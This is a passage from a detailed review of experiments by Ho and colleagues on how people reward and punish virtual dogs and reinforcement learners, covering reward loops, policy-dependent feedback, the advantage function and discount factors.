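The slider in Experiment 1a mixed typical reinforcers, shocks and treats, with verbal feedback, scolding and praise. If participants thought of the ends of the scale as incentives and the middle as messages, their loops would be hard to interpret. In Experiment 1b, Ho and colleagues gave 80 new participants the same 24 dogs but separated the two kinds of feedback. Forty participants used a physical scale (shock, tap, nothing, rub, biscuit) and forty used a verbal one (harsh scolding, scolding, nothing, praise, strong praise). The researchers changed the questions about dogs' preferences to match.

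| Participants who produced | Physical scale (of 40) | Verbal scale (of 40) |
|---|---|---|
| any of the loops | 36 | 35 |
| a loop on path tiles only | 28 | 27 |
| a loop through the garden | 27 | 22 |

Neither these differences nor the difference in average slider position was statistically significant. With 40 people per group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The gap for garden loops is 12.5 percentage points, with a rough 95% interval of −9 to +34. But if physical rewards had prompted people to think about incentives, there should have been fewer loops on the physical scale, and there were slightly more.

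This fits with other evidence that people don't rely much on the material effects of feedback. In experiments reported in *Punishment*, people expected punishments that communicated something but carried no material penalty to work as well as punishments that carried one. In some situations, they preferred the punishments without a penalty.

Experiment 1b is also the first independent repetition of the main finding. In it, 71 of 80 people (89%) produced loops, compared with 92% before. The experiment alone does not show that participants were communicating, because people who treat a biscuit like praise may be using both as messages or both as incentives, or may be rating each step from bad to good regardless of the slider's labels.

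The path counts are also relevant to state training. Of the 80 participants, 55 produced a loop on path tiles alone, which requires rewarding at least one backward step. Ho and colleagues do not report groups for this experiment, but the count shows that rewarding a dog for walking the wrong way along the path was not limited to the first sample.

### Teaching without a history

Ho and colleagues used a new dog for each step, which let them compare how different people responded to the same action without the influence of the dog's earlier behavior. They acknowledge the limitation that real teaching is continuous and a teacher normally responds to everything the learner has done.

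No participant in either experiment saw a dog walk round a loop, because the experimenters assembled the loops afterwards from responses to different dogs. Someone who praised one dog for stepping up and another for stepping back down had no occasion to notice that a single dog could repeat both steps indefinitely. Each dog also received only one response. Taken literally, the task was 24 one-step lessons, in which reinforcement and communication would require the same feedback. Participants knew that every dog would eventually have to manage the whole route, which gave them a reason to think further ahead, but the task did not require it.

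People may judge steps one at a time even when they know the learner will add up its rewards. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, observed experts writing rewards for reinforcement learning programs. The experts typically considered how good each action was in each state, although the programs would maximize the cumulative total, and as a result their rewards often specified the wrong task. They were setting incentives for a machine and had no reason to expect it to treat the rewards as messages. So a table of feedback that contains loops might come from a habit of rating each step separately, and not from any belief about how the learner will interpret the ratings.

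Someone using biscuits purely as incentives might plan to stop rewarding each step once a dog knew the way. Responses to unfamiliar dogs also cannot show whether a teacher would do this.

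## Feedback for a learner that improves on a fixed script

If teachers stop rewarding each step once a dog knows the way home, the loops in their early feedback matter much less. Ho and colleagues tested whether loops disappear this way in two experiments, 2a and 2b, in which each participant trained a single dog over many days.

### A dog that improves whatever the teacher does

The researchers fixed the dog's steps in advance, so it made the same progress whether a participant praised it, shocked it or ignored it. A dog that learned from its teacher would have behaved differently for each participant, which would have made their feedback hard to compare.

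In Experiment 2a, 37 people trained the dog for eight "game days". Each day it started on the bottom left tile and walked until it entered the house or had taken six steps. It wandered on days 1 and 2. The program then gave it a 55% chance of taking the correct step on day 3 and a 90% chance on days 4 and 5. On days 6 and 7 it went straight to the house. On day 8 it walked the six-step loop the researchers had analyzed in Experiment 1a: up, up, right, down, down, left.

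The researchers told participants that the dog would later do the task alone three times, and that their bonus depended on how well it did. In fact, everyone got the bonus. Participants seem to have believed that they were teaching the dog. On a five-point scale of how responsive the dog had been, nobody chose the lowest point, "not responsive at all", and the average was 3.45. All 37 rated their own training above 4 on a seven-point scale. But participants with mild doubts could have given the same answers.

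Participants noticed the dog's progress. They rated its ability after each day, and their ratings correlated with its programmed accuracy at 0.95 on average. It is less clear how well they judged its improvement from one day to the next. For the same 37 people, the average correlation for these judgments is 0.44 in the 2019 article but 0.85 in the 2015 conference paper, and neither publication explains the difference.

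### The loop after two perfect days and after seven

On day 8 of Experiment 2a, participants' responses to the six steps of the loop added up to +0.67 on average. The total was positive for 24 of the 37 participants, according to Ho and colleagues' conference paper, compared with 36 of 39 in Experiment 1a. Loops with a positive total were therefore less common in Experiment 2a, although most participants still produced one.

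Rewards for intermediate actions fell by about 0.03 a day from day 3 to day 8, but on the last day they still averaged about 0.65, more than praise (0.5). The dog had done the task perfectly only twice by then, so participants may not have had time to stop rewarding those actions. People gave larger rewards for steps nearer the house.

Experiment 2b gave its 41 participants more time. They saw the dog improve over four days and then go straight home on seven days in a row. The dog walked the loop on day 12 and went back to making frequent mistakes on day 13.

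| | Experiment 1a | Experiment 2a | Experiment 2b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 39 | 37 | 41 |
| Perfect days before the loop | none (a new dog for each step) | 2 | 7 |
| Average total for the six-step loop | +1.20 | +0.67 | +0.19 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.83 to 1.61 | 0.31 to 1.06 | −0.17 to 0.55 |
| Reward per intermediate action on that day | – | about 0.65 | about 0.43 |

After seven perfect days, the average total for the loop was no longer distinguishable from zero. This result supports the communication account less than any other in the series. On average, participants had done roughly what a designer of incentives should do, reducing the rewards for intermediate steps until the loop gave almost no total reward.

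The figures in the table allow a rough check on how they did it. The first three steps of the loop are all intermediate actions. If each received about 0.65 in Experiment 2a, the other three steps must have added up to about −1.3. The same calculation for Experiment 2b gives about −1.1. So the loop's total was lower in 2b because participants gave smaller rewards, not because they punished the dog more. The average total would have reached zero if the reward for each intermediate action had fallen slightly further, from 0.43 to about 0.37.

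The result of Experiment 2b can't be distinguished from zero, but the true value may not be zero, since the interval reaches 0.55. The difference between the two experiments (0.48) is also uncertain, with an approximate 95% interval from −0.04 to 1.00. The reported test implies a standard deviation of about 1.2 across participants, so many must have had totals well above zero and many well below it.

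Ho and colleagues reply that they tested only one loop, and that others may still have given the dog a positive net reward. The averages support this point. The six-step loop exposes the dog to more punishment because it includes two wrong steps, one into the garden and another inside it, while the four-tile loop includes only one. If participants in Experiment 2b punished the two wrong steps equally and did not punish the dog for leaving the garden, a dog walking the four-tile loop would have collected at least 0.31 per circuit, before discounting. This estimate assumes that people would have responded to the smaller loop as they did to the larger one, which nobody tested. It does suggest that a sufficiently patient dog could still have found a loop with a positive net reward.

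They also argue that anyone trying to remove loops could have done so quickly by cutting the rewards until even a mild punishment outweighed them. Intermediate rewards were still clearly above zero on day 12, and at the average rate of decline (just under 0.05 a day) they would have taken about nine more days to reach zero.

This second argument is less convincing because the participants had no reason to think anything was wrong. They had just watched the dog go straight home for a week. A teacher using treats as incentives would conclude that they worked, and she might worry that the dog would stop coming in without them. We would therefore expect many teachers who use rewards to reinforce behavior to keep giving them.

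The communication account also doesn't clearly predict that the rewards should continue. Seven rounds of praise for the first step up would raise the action-signaling learner's probability that the step is correct from 50% to 99.9%, and an eighth would add almost nothing. A teacher who only wanted to inform the dog could have stopped long before day 12, though she would have lost nothing by continuing.

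The generous rewards at the beginning are better evidence for Ho and colleagues' account than the smaller ones at the end. In Experiment 2b, the fitted line for intermediate rewards starts at 0.89, close to the value of a treat. A teacher who expected the dog to patiently maximize reward would have had good reason not to give such large rewards for intermediate steps while it was still learning. But Experiment 2b can't rule out that teachers rewarded generously at first and planned to withdraw the rewards later.

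### The same step, praised or scolded

If people change their rewards as a dog improves, a fixed table of feedback, like the ones from Experiment 1, doesn't capture those changes. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested more directly whether people would respond differently to the same step depending on how the dog had behaved before. Ho and Littman co-wrote the paper, so the work comes partly from the same group.

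Participants, again recruited on Mechanical Turk, had to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow tile as fast as possible without crossing green ones. The researchers told them that their dog was "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task and showed them examples of each. A bad dog walked straight through the green tiles. An alright dog avoided them but took a detour, starting with a step to the left. A good dog took the shortest permitted route.

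Each participant saw three rounds. The dog behaved according to its label in the first two, and every dog took the detour in the third. The researchers then compared participants' responses, on a scale from −50 to 50, to the first step of the third round, which was the same for everyone.

| Behavior in the first two rounds | What the detour then was | Mean response | Median response |
|---|---|---|---|
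| Bad | an improvement | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | no change | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | a decline | −10.8 | −18 |

Assuming the slider's labels were evenly spaced, as in the other dog experiments, a typical participant praised the step when it followed bad behavior and scolded it when it followed alright behavior. Responses after bad behavior differed significantly from those in each of the other two groups. The evidence that responses after bad behavior were positive is weaker, because that result was significant only on a one-sided test.

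This is *policy-dependent feedback*, meaning that the feedback for an action changes with how well the learner has been behaving. The three groups judged the same step by different standards. Each person took part in only one condition, so no individual switched from praise to scolding.

Neither version of the paper gives the number of participants. The means, standard deviations and test statistics suggest around 15 to 20 per group, which is small for responses that varied this much. There appears to be no direct replication. Responses may have varied partly because the detour was only a partial success. In *When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies*, Georgiou, Wang and colleagues had 36 people rate a robot during a card game and found that they gave different scores to the same failures.

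The labels are another concern, because telling people that a dog is "bad" and then showing it do better comes close to inviting praise. A replication without labels, in which people judged the dog for themselves, would be more convincing.

### Feedback as a measure of improvement

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that people's feedback resembles a quantity from reinforcement learning called the *advantage function*:

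A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is how well the learner is expected to do if it takes action a in state s and then acts as usual. V(s) is how well it is expected to do if it acts as usual from state s onward, so it is the average of the Q values, weighted by how often the learner takes each action in that state. The advantage is how much better or worse an action is than the learner's current behavior. Q measures success at the teacher's intended task in this equation, whereas in the earlier equation for the reward-maximizing learner it measured the feedback the learner could collect.

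Suppose a dog comes to a fork where it can cross the flowerbed, take a long way round, or take a short path. These choices are worth 0, 6 and 10 to its owner. For simplicity, the dog behaves perfectly after the fork. The table shows the advantage of each choice as the dog's habits improve.

| What the dog usually does | V | Crosses the flowerbed | Takes the long way | Takes the short path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
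| Crosses 90% of the time, others 5% each | 0.8 | −0.8 | +5.2 | +9.2 |
| Takes the long way 80%, others 10% each | 5.8 | −5.8 | +0.2 | +4.2 |
| Takes the short path 90%, others 5% each | 9.3 | −9.3 | −3.3 | +0.7 |
| Always takes the short path | 10 | −10 | −4 | 0 |

The reward for the short path falls from 9.2 to 0 as the dog adopts it. The long way earns praise at first, when the dog would otherwise usually go through the flowerbed, and criticism later, when the dog could be expected to do better. MacGlashan and colleagues make a similar general argument for three actions in an earlier version of their paper.

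The basic action-signaling model predicts neither change. Only the short path belongs to the target policy, so the teacher should praise it and punish the other two choices in every row of the table. Ho and colleagues acknowledge in their conference paper that their model doesn't fully explain the diminishing rewards, and they suggest adding the teacher's beliefs about what the learner already knows. A learner built on the basic model would also misread a teacher who changed her standards. If she praised the long way once and later scolded it once, the two signals would cancel out, and the learner would be as unsure about it as before the lesson.

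Advantage feedback would also deal with loops. Once a dog circles by habit, each step of the circle is what it usually does, so each step has an advantage of zero and earns no reward. A step toward the house would then earn one. A teacher's early feedback could still produce a loop, but she would not reward the dog for settling into it, provided that she noticed what the dog was doing and adjusted.

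The function only partly describes the feedback people actually give, though. It implies that a dog with perfect habits should get nothing for a correct step, but participants in Experiment 2b were still giving about 0.43 after seven perfect days. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021), a theoretical paper, uses the more general property that advantages always average zero when weighted by how often the learner takes each action. Every row of the fork example has this property, but the feedback people give a dog that goes straight home day after day does not, because they praise it a good deal and have nothing to criticize.

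The function doesn't fit all of MacGlashan and colleagues' own data either. When an alright dog takes its usual detour, the advantage is zero, yet participants who saw this gave the most negative responses of the three groups. According to the function, a decline from good behavior should have drawn the harshest responses, but the responses to it were slightly milder, though the difference was not significant. Perhaps participants who had already scolded the alright dog for its detour in two rounds expected it to have improved by the third. In any case, they seem to have compared the dog with the target as well as with its own past. The experiment supports the general idea that people take the learner's recent behavior into account more than it supports the exact formula. MacGlashan and colleagues used the formula to design a learning algorithm, COACH, which can be useful to a programmer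 even if people follow the formula only loosely.

### Why rewards fade

People also reward less over time in other settings. MacGlashan and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which trainers gave less feedback as learning went on, and *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”* (2023) found that both good-or-bad ratings and ratings on a numerical scale changed over time. The advantage function predicts that rewards will shrink as the learner improves, but the decline has other possible explanations.

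One explanation is that teachers wean the learner, as Ho and colleagues suggested in 2015. Participants knew that the dog would have to perform alone and that money depended on it, so they had an obvious reason to get it used to working without treats. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that textbooks on behavior modification teach animal trainers to gradually reduce rewards for behavior the animal has adopted, and to reward an imperfect action only while it is an improvement. Fading and policy-dependent feedback are therefore compatible with using rewards as reinforcement. They count against the narrower idea that teachers use a fixed set of incentives.

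In Experiment 2b, rewards fell for every step, including the final one, entering the house. Weaning explains this detail less well. A teacher who wanted to keep the dog motivated would probably withdraw the reward for entering the house last, since that reward can sustain the whole route.

Participants may also have become tired or bored. The slider started at "doing nothing", so someone losing interest would tend to leave it near the middle. But a bored participant should punish less as well as reward less, and on the day of the loop people still responded strongly to the dog's mistakes. By the estimate above, feedback for the last three steps of the loop added up to about −1.1 in Experiment 2b, whereas a teacher who scolded the two wrong steps and praised the correct one would have given −0.5. The loop came as a surprise after a week of perfect behavior, so it may have regained people's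 attention. In *How Humans Teach Agents* (2012), Knox, Stone and colleagues had a learner behave worse when its trainer gave feedback less often. Its mistakes brought more feedback, which suggests that trainers who have stopped responding are often still paying attention.

Fatigue is a poor explanation for the results of MacGlashan and colleagues, because their lesson lasted only three rounds and the groups differed in whether they praised or scolded the step, not just in how strongly they responded. Fatigue may still have contributed to the fading in Experiment 2b, which lasted 13 days.

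A third explanation, and the one most favorable to the communication account, is that teachers say less once the learner has understood. People don't usually keep telling someone that a step is right when both of them know it, and doing so can convey something unintended. Ho and colleagues cite research by Wulf-Uwe Meyer and others on how students interpret praise. Students who thought a teacher didn't know their ability took praise as a good sign and criticism as a bad one. When they thought the teacher did know it, the pattern reversed, presumably because praise for something easy suggests low expectations. The basic action-signaling model leaves this out, but Ho and colleagues say it could be extended to make feedback depend on the teacher's view of the learner's competence as well as on whether the action was correct.

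A dog that forgets what it has learned could help to separate these explanations. If teachers had stopped giving feedback because the dog understood, they should start praising correct steps again as soon as it seemed not to. Tired teachers would have no particular reason to do so. Teachers who were weaning the dog off rewards might also bring them back, so a relapse would be better for identifying fatigue than for telling weaning from communication. Experiment 2b ended with such a relapse on day 13, but the 2019 article doesn't report how participants responded.

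## Feedback for learners that respond to it

The dogs in Experiment 2 improved regardless of their teachers' feedback, so they never circled to collect rewards. In Experiments 3a, 3b and 3c, Ho and colleagues gave people reward-maximizing and action-signaling learners that did respond to feedback. If a learner exploited the rewards, its teacher could now see this and change the rewards.

Each of the three studies had 180 participants, 30 for each of six learners. Each participant trained one learner for ten days, and a day ended when the learner reached the goal or had taken ten steps. Five buttons replaced the slider because most people had used only its five marks. The researchers told participants that the learner would learn from their feedback, but not how, and that their bonus depended on how well it later did on its own.

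In Experiment 3a, the dog took the step it thought best 80% of the time and otherwise took a random other step. In Experiment 3b, it always took the step it thought best, so its behavior directly showed what it had learned. Experiment 3c brought back the random steps and replaced the dog with Alex, a four-year-old who plays in the mud. Alex has to walk to the bathroom along the wooden floor and keep off the white carpet. The map was the same, but the feedback was entirely verbal, from harsh scolding to high praise.

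### The six learners

Four of the learners maximized reward. A *model-free* learner adjusts its estimate of what each step is worth by trial and error, much as an animal forms a habit. A *model-based* learner has a map of the yard. It records what the teacher gave for each step and plans the route that will earn the most reward, so when the feedback for one step changes, it can revise its whole plan at once.

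Each kind had a neutral and an optimistic version, which differed in what they expected from steps they had not yet tried. The other two learners treated feedback as signals but started with different assumptions about what a teacher might want.

| Learner | What it assumes at the start |
|---|---|
| Model-free, neutral | every step is worth 0 in the long run |
| Model-free, optimistic | every step is worth 3.5 in the long run |
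| Model-based, neutral | every step earns 0 |
| Model-based, optimistic | every step earns 1, as much as a treat |
| Action-signaling, uniform prior | all 2,592 policies are equally likely |
| Action-signaling, state-reward prior | the target is one of 398 policies that would be best if each tile were worth +1, 0 or −1 |

The starting values affect how much a reward maximizer explores. A neutral dog that has earned praise for going up has no reason to try going right. An optimistic dog usually earns less than it expected from the steps it has tried, so it tries others. It takes longer to settle down, but it is more likely to find a loop that earns net positive reward.

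Ho and colleagues report most of the learners' settings. The learning rate was 0.9, so each new response replaced 90% of what the learner had stored about a step. Model-free learners also passed some of the credit for a reward back to the steps just before it. Ho and colleagues don't give the discount factor γ for these experiments, although they use 0.9 in an earlier illustration. This omission matters because a dog has to value future rewards fairly highly to exploit a loop.

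### Simulated teachers

Before looking at what people did, Ho and colleagues checked that the learners could be taught in ten days. They simulated 1,000 teachers for each learner, and each teacher followed one of two fixed patterns of feedback. An incentive-style teacher gave a large reward for entering the house from the path, a moderate punishment for entering the garden or walking backward, and nothing for the intermediate steps. A signal-style teacher gave the same large reward at the end, but also a moderate reward for each step forward along the path or out of the garden, and a moderate punishment for anything else.

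Incentive-style feedback eventually taught all six learners, including the two action-signaling ones. Model-based learners typically learned the route faster than model-free ones, and neutral learners faster than optimistic ones. Signal-style feedback worked mainly for the action-signaling learners. Among the reward maximizers, the neutral model-free learner did noticeably better with it than the others because it stuck to rewards it already knew about, which made it less likely to discover the loop.

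The simulations also suggest a lower bound for the missing discount factor, γ. If "moderate" means 0.5 and "large" means 1, the signal-style pattern matches the earlier worked example, where circling is worth more than going home only when γ is above about 0.83. A model-based dog with a lower γ would have learned the route from this pattern. The model-based dogs mostly failed, so their γ was probably above 0.83.

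A teacher who wasn't sure what kind of learner she had would therefore have been safest using incentive-style feedback. It would have worked almost as well as communicative feedback with a signal reader, and it would have prevented the loop with a reward maximizer.

### What people managed to teach

By the last four days, learners of every type mostly stayed on the path. Experiments 3a and 3c found no detectable difference between the types. In Experiment 3b, the action-signaling dogs were on the path almost all the time, and the odds of a reward maximizer being on it were about 27 to 1.

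The results were different for reaching the house. Ho and colleagues counted a day as a success if the learner finished in fewer than seven steps. On this grid it can only arrive after an even number of steps, so a success took four or six. The researchers estimated how the odds of success depended on the type of learner, and the table gives the coefficients in log odds. A positive coefficient means the first learner named was more likely to succeed. All the coefficients are statistically significant at the 5% level.

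| Comparison | 3a (dog, some random steps) | 3b (dog, no random steps) | 3c (child, some random steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-signaling vs. reward-maximizing | 0.35 | 1.71 | 0.40 |
| The same, change per day | +0.07 | +1.03 | +0.11 |
| Model-based vs. model-free | −0.48 | −5.21 | −0.79 |
| Neutral vs. optimistic | 0.44 | 2.00 | −0.36 |
| Uniform vs. state-reward prior | 0.57 | 1.38 | 0.39 |

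The first row looks modest, but it describes the gap at the start of training, and the second row shows the gap growing every day. Ho and colleagues do not state how they coded the comparisons. The standard errors in their companion analysis of rewards fit a coding in which the full gap between signaling and maximizing learners is 1.5 times the coefficient. On that reading, a typical action-signaling dog in Experiment 3a succeeded on the last day with a probability of about 64%, and a typical reward maximizer with a probability of about 27%. For the child in Experiment 3c, the figures are about 68% and 18%. (These percentages, and the benchmarks that follow, are new calculations.)

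Two benchmarks help to interpret these results. Even a dog that had learned the route perfectly would sometimes take a random step. If each one adds two extra steps, the dog will finish within six steps on about 67% of days. A dog that chose every step at random would do so on about 22%. So people taught the signal readers about as well as anyone could have, while by this measure the reward maximizers ended up little better than dogs wandering at random. The reward maximizers had learned to keep off the flowerbeds but not to go in.

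The coefficients for Experiment 3b are harder to convert to percentages. A dog that never acts at random tends to keep succeeding or keep failing from day to day, which pushes the estimates in this kind of model to extremes. The main difference is still in the same direction as in the other two studies.

Ho's thesis describes an earlier run of Experiment 3a, with 118 participants and only four of the learners, in which some dogs did not reliably learn to enter the house from the tile beside it. The action-signaling dogs eventually went in from that tile 80% of the time, the most their random steps allowed. The model-free dogs went in only about half the time throughout, and going in never became the model-based dogs' most common choice. Some dogs turned back along the path and then came forward again, while others went down into the garden and back round to the path.

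A teacher could make turning back attractive without rewarding backward steps. Suppose she praises the dog for stepping from the corner to the tile beside the house, ignores it when it steps back, and gives it a treat for going in. If γ is 0.9, pacing between those two tiles is worth 0.45 / (1 − 0.81), or about 2.37, to a dog standing beside the house, while the treat is worth only 1.

Among the signal readers, people did better at first with the learner that treated all policies as equally likely. Ho and colleagues explain that the state-reward learner is initially biased toward treating the path tiles as good in themselves, so the teacher has to show it that only the house is. The learner overcame this bias fairly quickly, but it still slowed people down on this task, even though the bias fit the way many people in Experiment 1 had rewarded the path itself.

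### Teachers kept paying for intermediate steps

If teachers had noticed their dog exploiting the rewards for intermediate steps, those training a dog that maximized rewards should have reduced those rewards more than those training a dog that treated rewards as signals.

In Experiment 3a, the estimated difference in average rewards between the two groups was almost zero, and the standard error was small enough to rule out a gap of more than about 0.03, on a scale where praise is 0.5. Model-based dogs, which were best equipped to exploit rewards, received about 0.05 more than model-free dogs. In Experiment 3b, people training reward maximizers gave somewhat larger rewards for the later intermediate steps. In Experiment 3c, the type of learner made no detectable difference.

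This is the strongest result of the three studies because many participants watched a dog come to the door and turn round, yet kept rewarding it for coming back. In the first two experiments, a teacher could create a loop without ever seeing its consequences. Ho and colleagues conclude that people keep using feedback to communicate even when it isn't working.

Experiment 3b fits this conclusion less well than the other two. Rewards for intermediate steps fell by only about 0.01 a day in Experiments 3a and 3c, but by about 0.03 a day in 3b, where the fitted average was about 0.38 on day 10. In the worked example, the loop stops being worthwhile for a dog with a γ of 0.9 when these rewards fall to just under 0.35, so the average teacher in 3b had nearly removed the incentive to loop by day 10.

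The decline in rewards was about the same for both kinds of learner, which Ho and colleagues take as evidence that people were not adapting. But teachers in the two groups may have had different reasons for giving less reward. Most action-signaling dogs had learned the route, and Experiment 2 showed that people reward a dog less once it has. Many of the reward maximizers hadn't learned it, so their teachers lacked that reason. If those teachers cut their rewards just as fast, some of them may have been reacting to the loops, which a comparison between the groups can't detect.

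Ho's thesis contains direct evidence that some people did react. It reports an earlier run of Experiment 3b with 175 participants, in which the optimistic learners had somewhat lower starting values. After the task, a number of participants wrote that they had realized the dog was trying to get more rewards out of them, and had changed the size of their rewards. Quite a few reward maximizers walked the route perfectly on at least one day:

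| Learner | Dogs with at least one perfect day |
|---|---|
| Action-signaling, uniform prior | 31 of 31 |
| Action-signaling, state-reward prior | 26 of 28 |
| Model-free, neutral | 26 of 30 |
| Model-based, neutral | 21 of 30 |
| Model-based, optimistic | 10 of 25 |
| Model-free, optimistic | 2 of 30 |

Ho aligned these participants' feedback to each dog's first perfect day and found that teachers of reward maximizers had reduced their rewards for intermediate steps enough to remove the loops. He concluded that teachers switch strategies when a dog's behavior is transparent. The 2019 article, which reports a new sample, concludes that they don't, even when the dog takes no random steps.

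Both conclusions go a little too far. The thesis looks only at teachers who succeeded, and with most reward maximizers a teacher could hardly succeed without lowering the rewards. That these teachers lowered them doesn't show how many did it on purpose, or how many others saw the problem but failed to fix it. The 2019 analysis includes everyone, but its averages could easily hide a minority who caught on. Taken together, the most plausible reading is that people begin by signaling and most continue to, but some work out what the dog is doing if it behaves consistently enough.

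In his thesis, Ho also found that participants who said they would rather have a 15% chance of a million dollars than a certain $500 were more likely to train a reward maximizer successfully. He uses this question as a rough measure of reflective thinking and infers that switching takes deliberate effort. He examined several personal characteristics, so the result could be a coincidence.

### Better at maximizing, harder to train

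Ho and colleagues' second argument is based on differences among the reward maximizers. If people designed their rewards for a learner that maximizes, they should have done best with the learners that maximize well. Instead, the better a learner was at maximizing reward, the less well people seemed to train it. Model-free dogs did better than model-based ones, and neutral dogs did better than optimistic ones. When dogs went home, it was often only because they hadn't discovered that they could get more reward by staying outside.

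The comparison of model-based and model-free dogs is good evidence for this. Model-based dogs usually learned faster when simulated teachers gave incentive-style feedback. They did worse when people trained them, so slow learning can't be the reason.

The comparison of neutral and optimistic dogs is less convincing, because optimistic dogs were slower even with incentive-style feedback. An optimistic dog has 22 possible steps to investigate before its optimism wears off, and it could take at most 100 steps in ten days. Some of its poor performance with human teachers would probably have occurred with any teacher.

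The pattern also varies. In the thesis, the optimistic model-based dog succeeded more often than the optimistic model-free one (10 of 25 versus 2 of 30). In Experiment 3c, model-based learners started well behind but improved faster, by 0.13 log odds a day. At that rate, they would have caught up by about day 6 and been ahead at the end. Ho and colleagues mention the faster improvement but still describe people as less successful with model-based learners, which is true of the first half of training.

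The inverse relation is a tendency that depends on the learner, the amount of randomness and the day. It still counts against the idea that people had a capable reward maximizer in mind, since nothing in the data suggests that being good at maximizing helped a learner much early on.

### Failing to adapt or failing to diagnose

Participants may have kept signaling because they were committed to it, or because they never found out what was wrong.

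Ten days was long enough for a simulated teacher to train the dog if it used the right feedback from the first step. A person who began by using feedback as signals first had to notice the dog learning the wrong behavior, guess why, and retrain it. The retraining could have been quick, because with a learning rate of 0.9, a model-based dog gives the first feedback on a step a weight of only about 1% after receiving feedback on that step twice more. But noticing the problem may have taken most of the ten days. In Experiment 3b the reward maximizers were still improving from day to day, so a longer experiment might have narrowed the gap.

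The random steps made the dogs' behavior harder to interpret. When a dog in Experiment 3a turned away from the door, it might have been seeking another reward or just taking a random step. Even a dog that turns back every time looks much like one that hasn't understood the last part of the lesson. The natural way to correct a misunderstanding is to repeat the message, by scolding the dog when it turns back and praising it warmly when it comes forward again. But if the dog is maximizing reward, that praise makes turning back worthwhile.

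*Mentalizing and heuristics as distinct cognitive strategies in human teaching* describes experiments in which some participants taught by reasoning about what the learner knew, while others used rules of thumb that took less effort. More participants reasoned about the learner when an additional task helped them make the inference. Participants in the dog experiments had no such help. They saw only the dog's steps, and nobody suggested to them that the dog might be trying to get the rewards.

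Better information might not have been enough, however. In *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners*, Chuang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) let some participants preview how each possible reward would change a virtual dog's preferences, but this did not detectably raise their success rate. Someone can know how a reward will affect the dog's next choice without realizing that the dog is planning a loop.

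Even if people simply failed to recognize that the dog was maximizing reward, part of Ho and colleagues' argument would still stand. People who assumed from the start that dogs try to collect as much reward as they can would have had an obvious explanation for a dog that kept coming back for more. Few people acted on that explanation, which suggests that this wasn't their default assumption. But the experiments can't show that people would keep signaling to a learner they knew to be a patient reward maximizer, because nobody told the participants that their dog was one.

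Participants' failure to diagnose the loop also does not show that they intended their feedback as communication. A teacher who used rewards as incentives, but thought the dog cared only about immediate rewards, would have been just as puzzled to see it turn away from a treat at the door.

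## Other explanations of the same behavior

The most serious rival to Ho and colleagues' account is that teachers believe the dog is short-sighted. A dog that cares only about the next reward won't accept a punishment now to earn a reward later, so a teacher who believes this can use rewards as incentives and still reward every correct step without worrying about loops. This would explain the loops without assuming that teachers meant the rewards as messages.

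### Incentives for a short-sighted dog

A reward maximizer with a discount factor γ of 0 makes the same choices as a signal reader if each has seen one response to every step. Their teachers also behave alike. From the start tile, a treat at the door is three steps in the future, so it has no value to a dog with γ = 0 and can't draw it along the path. To steer such a dog with incentives, the teacher has to make each correct step immediately more rewarding than the alternatives. She will praise correct steps and scold wrong ones, the pattern that Ho and colleagues treat as typical of communication.

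It is unclear which hypothesis a learner with γ = 0 belongs to. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* describes TAMER, a program that learns from human feedback and ignores later rewards, on the assumption that the trainer has already taken the future into account. If the trainer has done so, praise for a step is a judgment about where that step leads. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore list TAMER among the methods that interpret feedback as a comment on behavior, although it could equally be called a reward maximizer that counts only immediate rewards.

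The dog-preference questions in Experiment 1a partly answer the objection. A dog with γ = 0 would refuse two scoldings followed by four praises, since only the first scolding would count, but 35 of 39 participants said that a dog would accept them. Few can therefore have believed in a completely short-sighted dog. A moderately short-sighted one is harder to exclude, because a dog with a γ between 0.79 and about 0.83 would accept that sequence and still go home. If participants thought that rewards matter twice as much to a dog as punishments, the range widens to between 0.61 and 0.77. (These values, like the worked examples below, are new calculations.)

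The answers are more informative about the state trainers, whose dogs gain by pacing up and down the path once γ is above 0.5. Only four participants did not expect the dog to accept the scoldings, so at least 12 of the 16 state trainers did. For that expectation to fit a γ below 0.5, they would have had to think praise was more than three times as strong as scolding.

Another difficulty is that the questions described a whole sequence and asked what a dog would prefer. A participant might think a dog would be happier on balance with four praises and two scoldings, without thinking that the dog could foresee the praise as it stepped into the flowerbed.

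### Four tiles and a door

Chuang and colleagues, including Ho and Austerweil, tested the short-sightedness explanation more directly in a 2021 conference paper. They had people train reward learners with different discount factors, expecting people to do best with the learner closest to the one they had in mind.

The yard was a row of four tiles with a door at the right-hand end. The dog could step only left or right. It started on the tile next to the door and was put back there each time it went in. Participants had to get it to plan to go right from every tile, including tiles it would rarely visit if it kept going straight in. Each participant trained three dogs, with 40 steps per dog. The dog usually followed its plan, but on 10% of steps it moved in a random direction, and a squirrel appeared on that side to explain why.

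Participants gave feedback from −1 to 1 with a slider, or pressed a button to do nothing. A "brain scanner" above the yard showed the dog's current preference and plan for each tile. The display changed as participants moved the slider, before they committed to a response. They had to pass a quiz on the instructions before starting.

Four of the learners were Q-learners, the trial-and-error type labeled model-free in Experiment 3, and the fifth was an action-signaling learner. The group sizes in the table come from the paper's preprint, and the counts of dogs are calculated from the published percentages.

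| Learner | Participants | Dogs trained successfully | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learner, γ = 0 | 57 | 96 of 171 | 56% |
| Q-learner, γ = 0.1 | 57 | 88 of 171 | 51% |
| Q-learner, γ = 0.45 | 57 | 72 of 171 | 42% |
| Q-learner, γ = 0.9 | 68 | 58 of 204 | 28% |
| Action-signaling | 66 | 70 of 198 | 35% |

Three of the ten pairwise differences were statistically significant. People did better with γ = 0 than with γ = 0.9 or the signaling learner, and better with γ = 0.1 than with γ = 0.9. The success rate rose steadily as γ fell, but the differences in success rate between neighboring values of γ were not significant. The signaling learner's small lead over the patient Q-learner was not significant either, so the experiment did not reproduce the clear advantage that signal readers had in Experiment 3.

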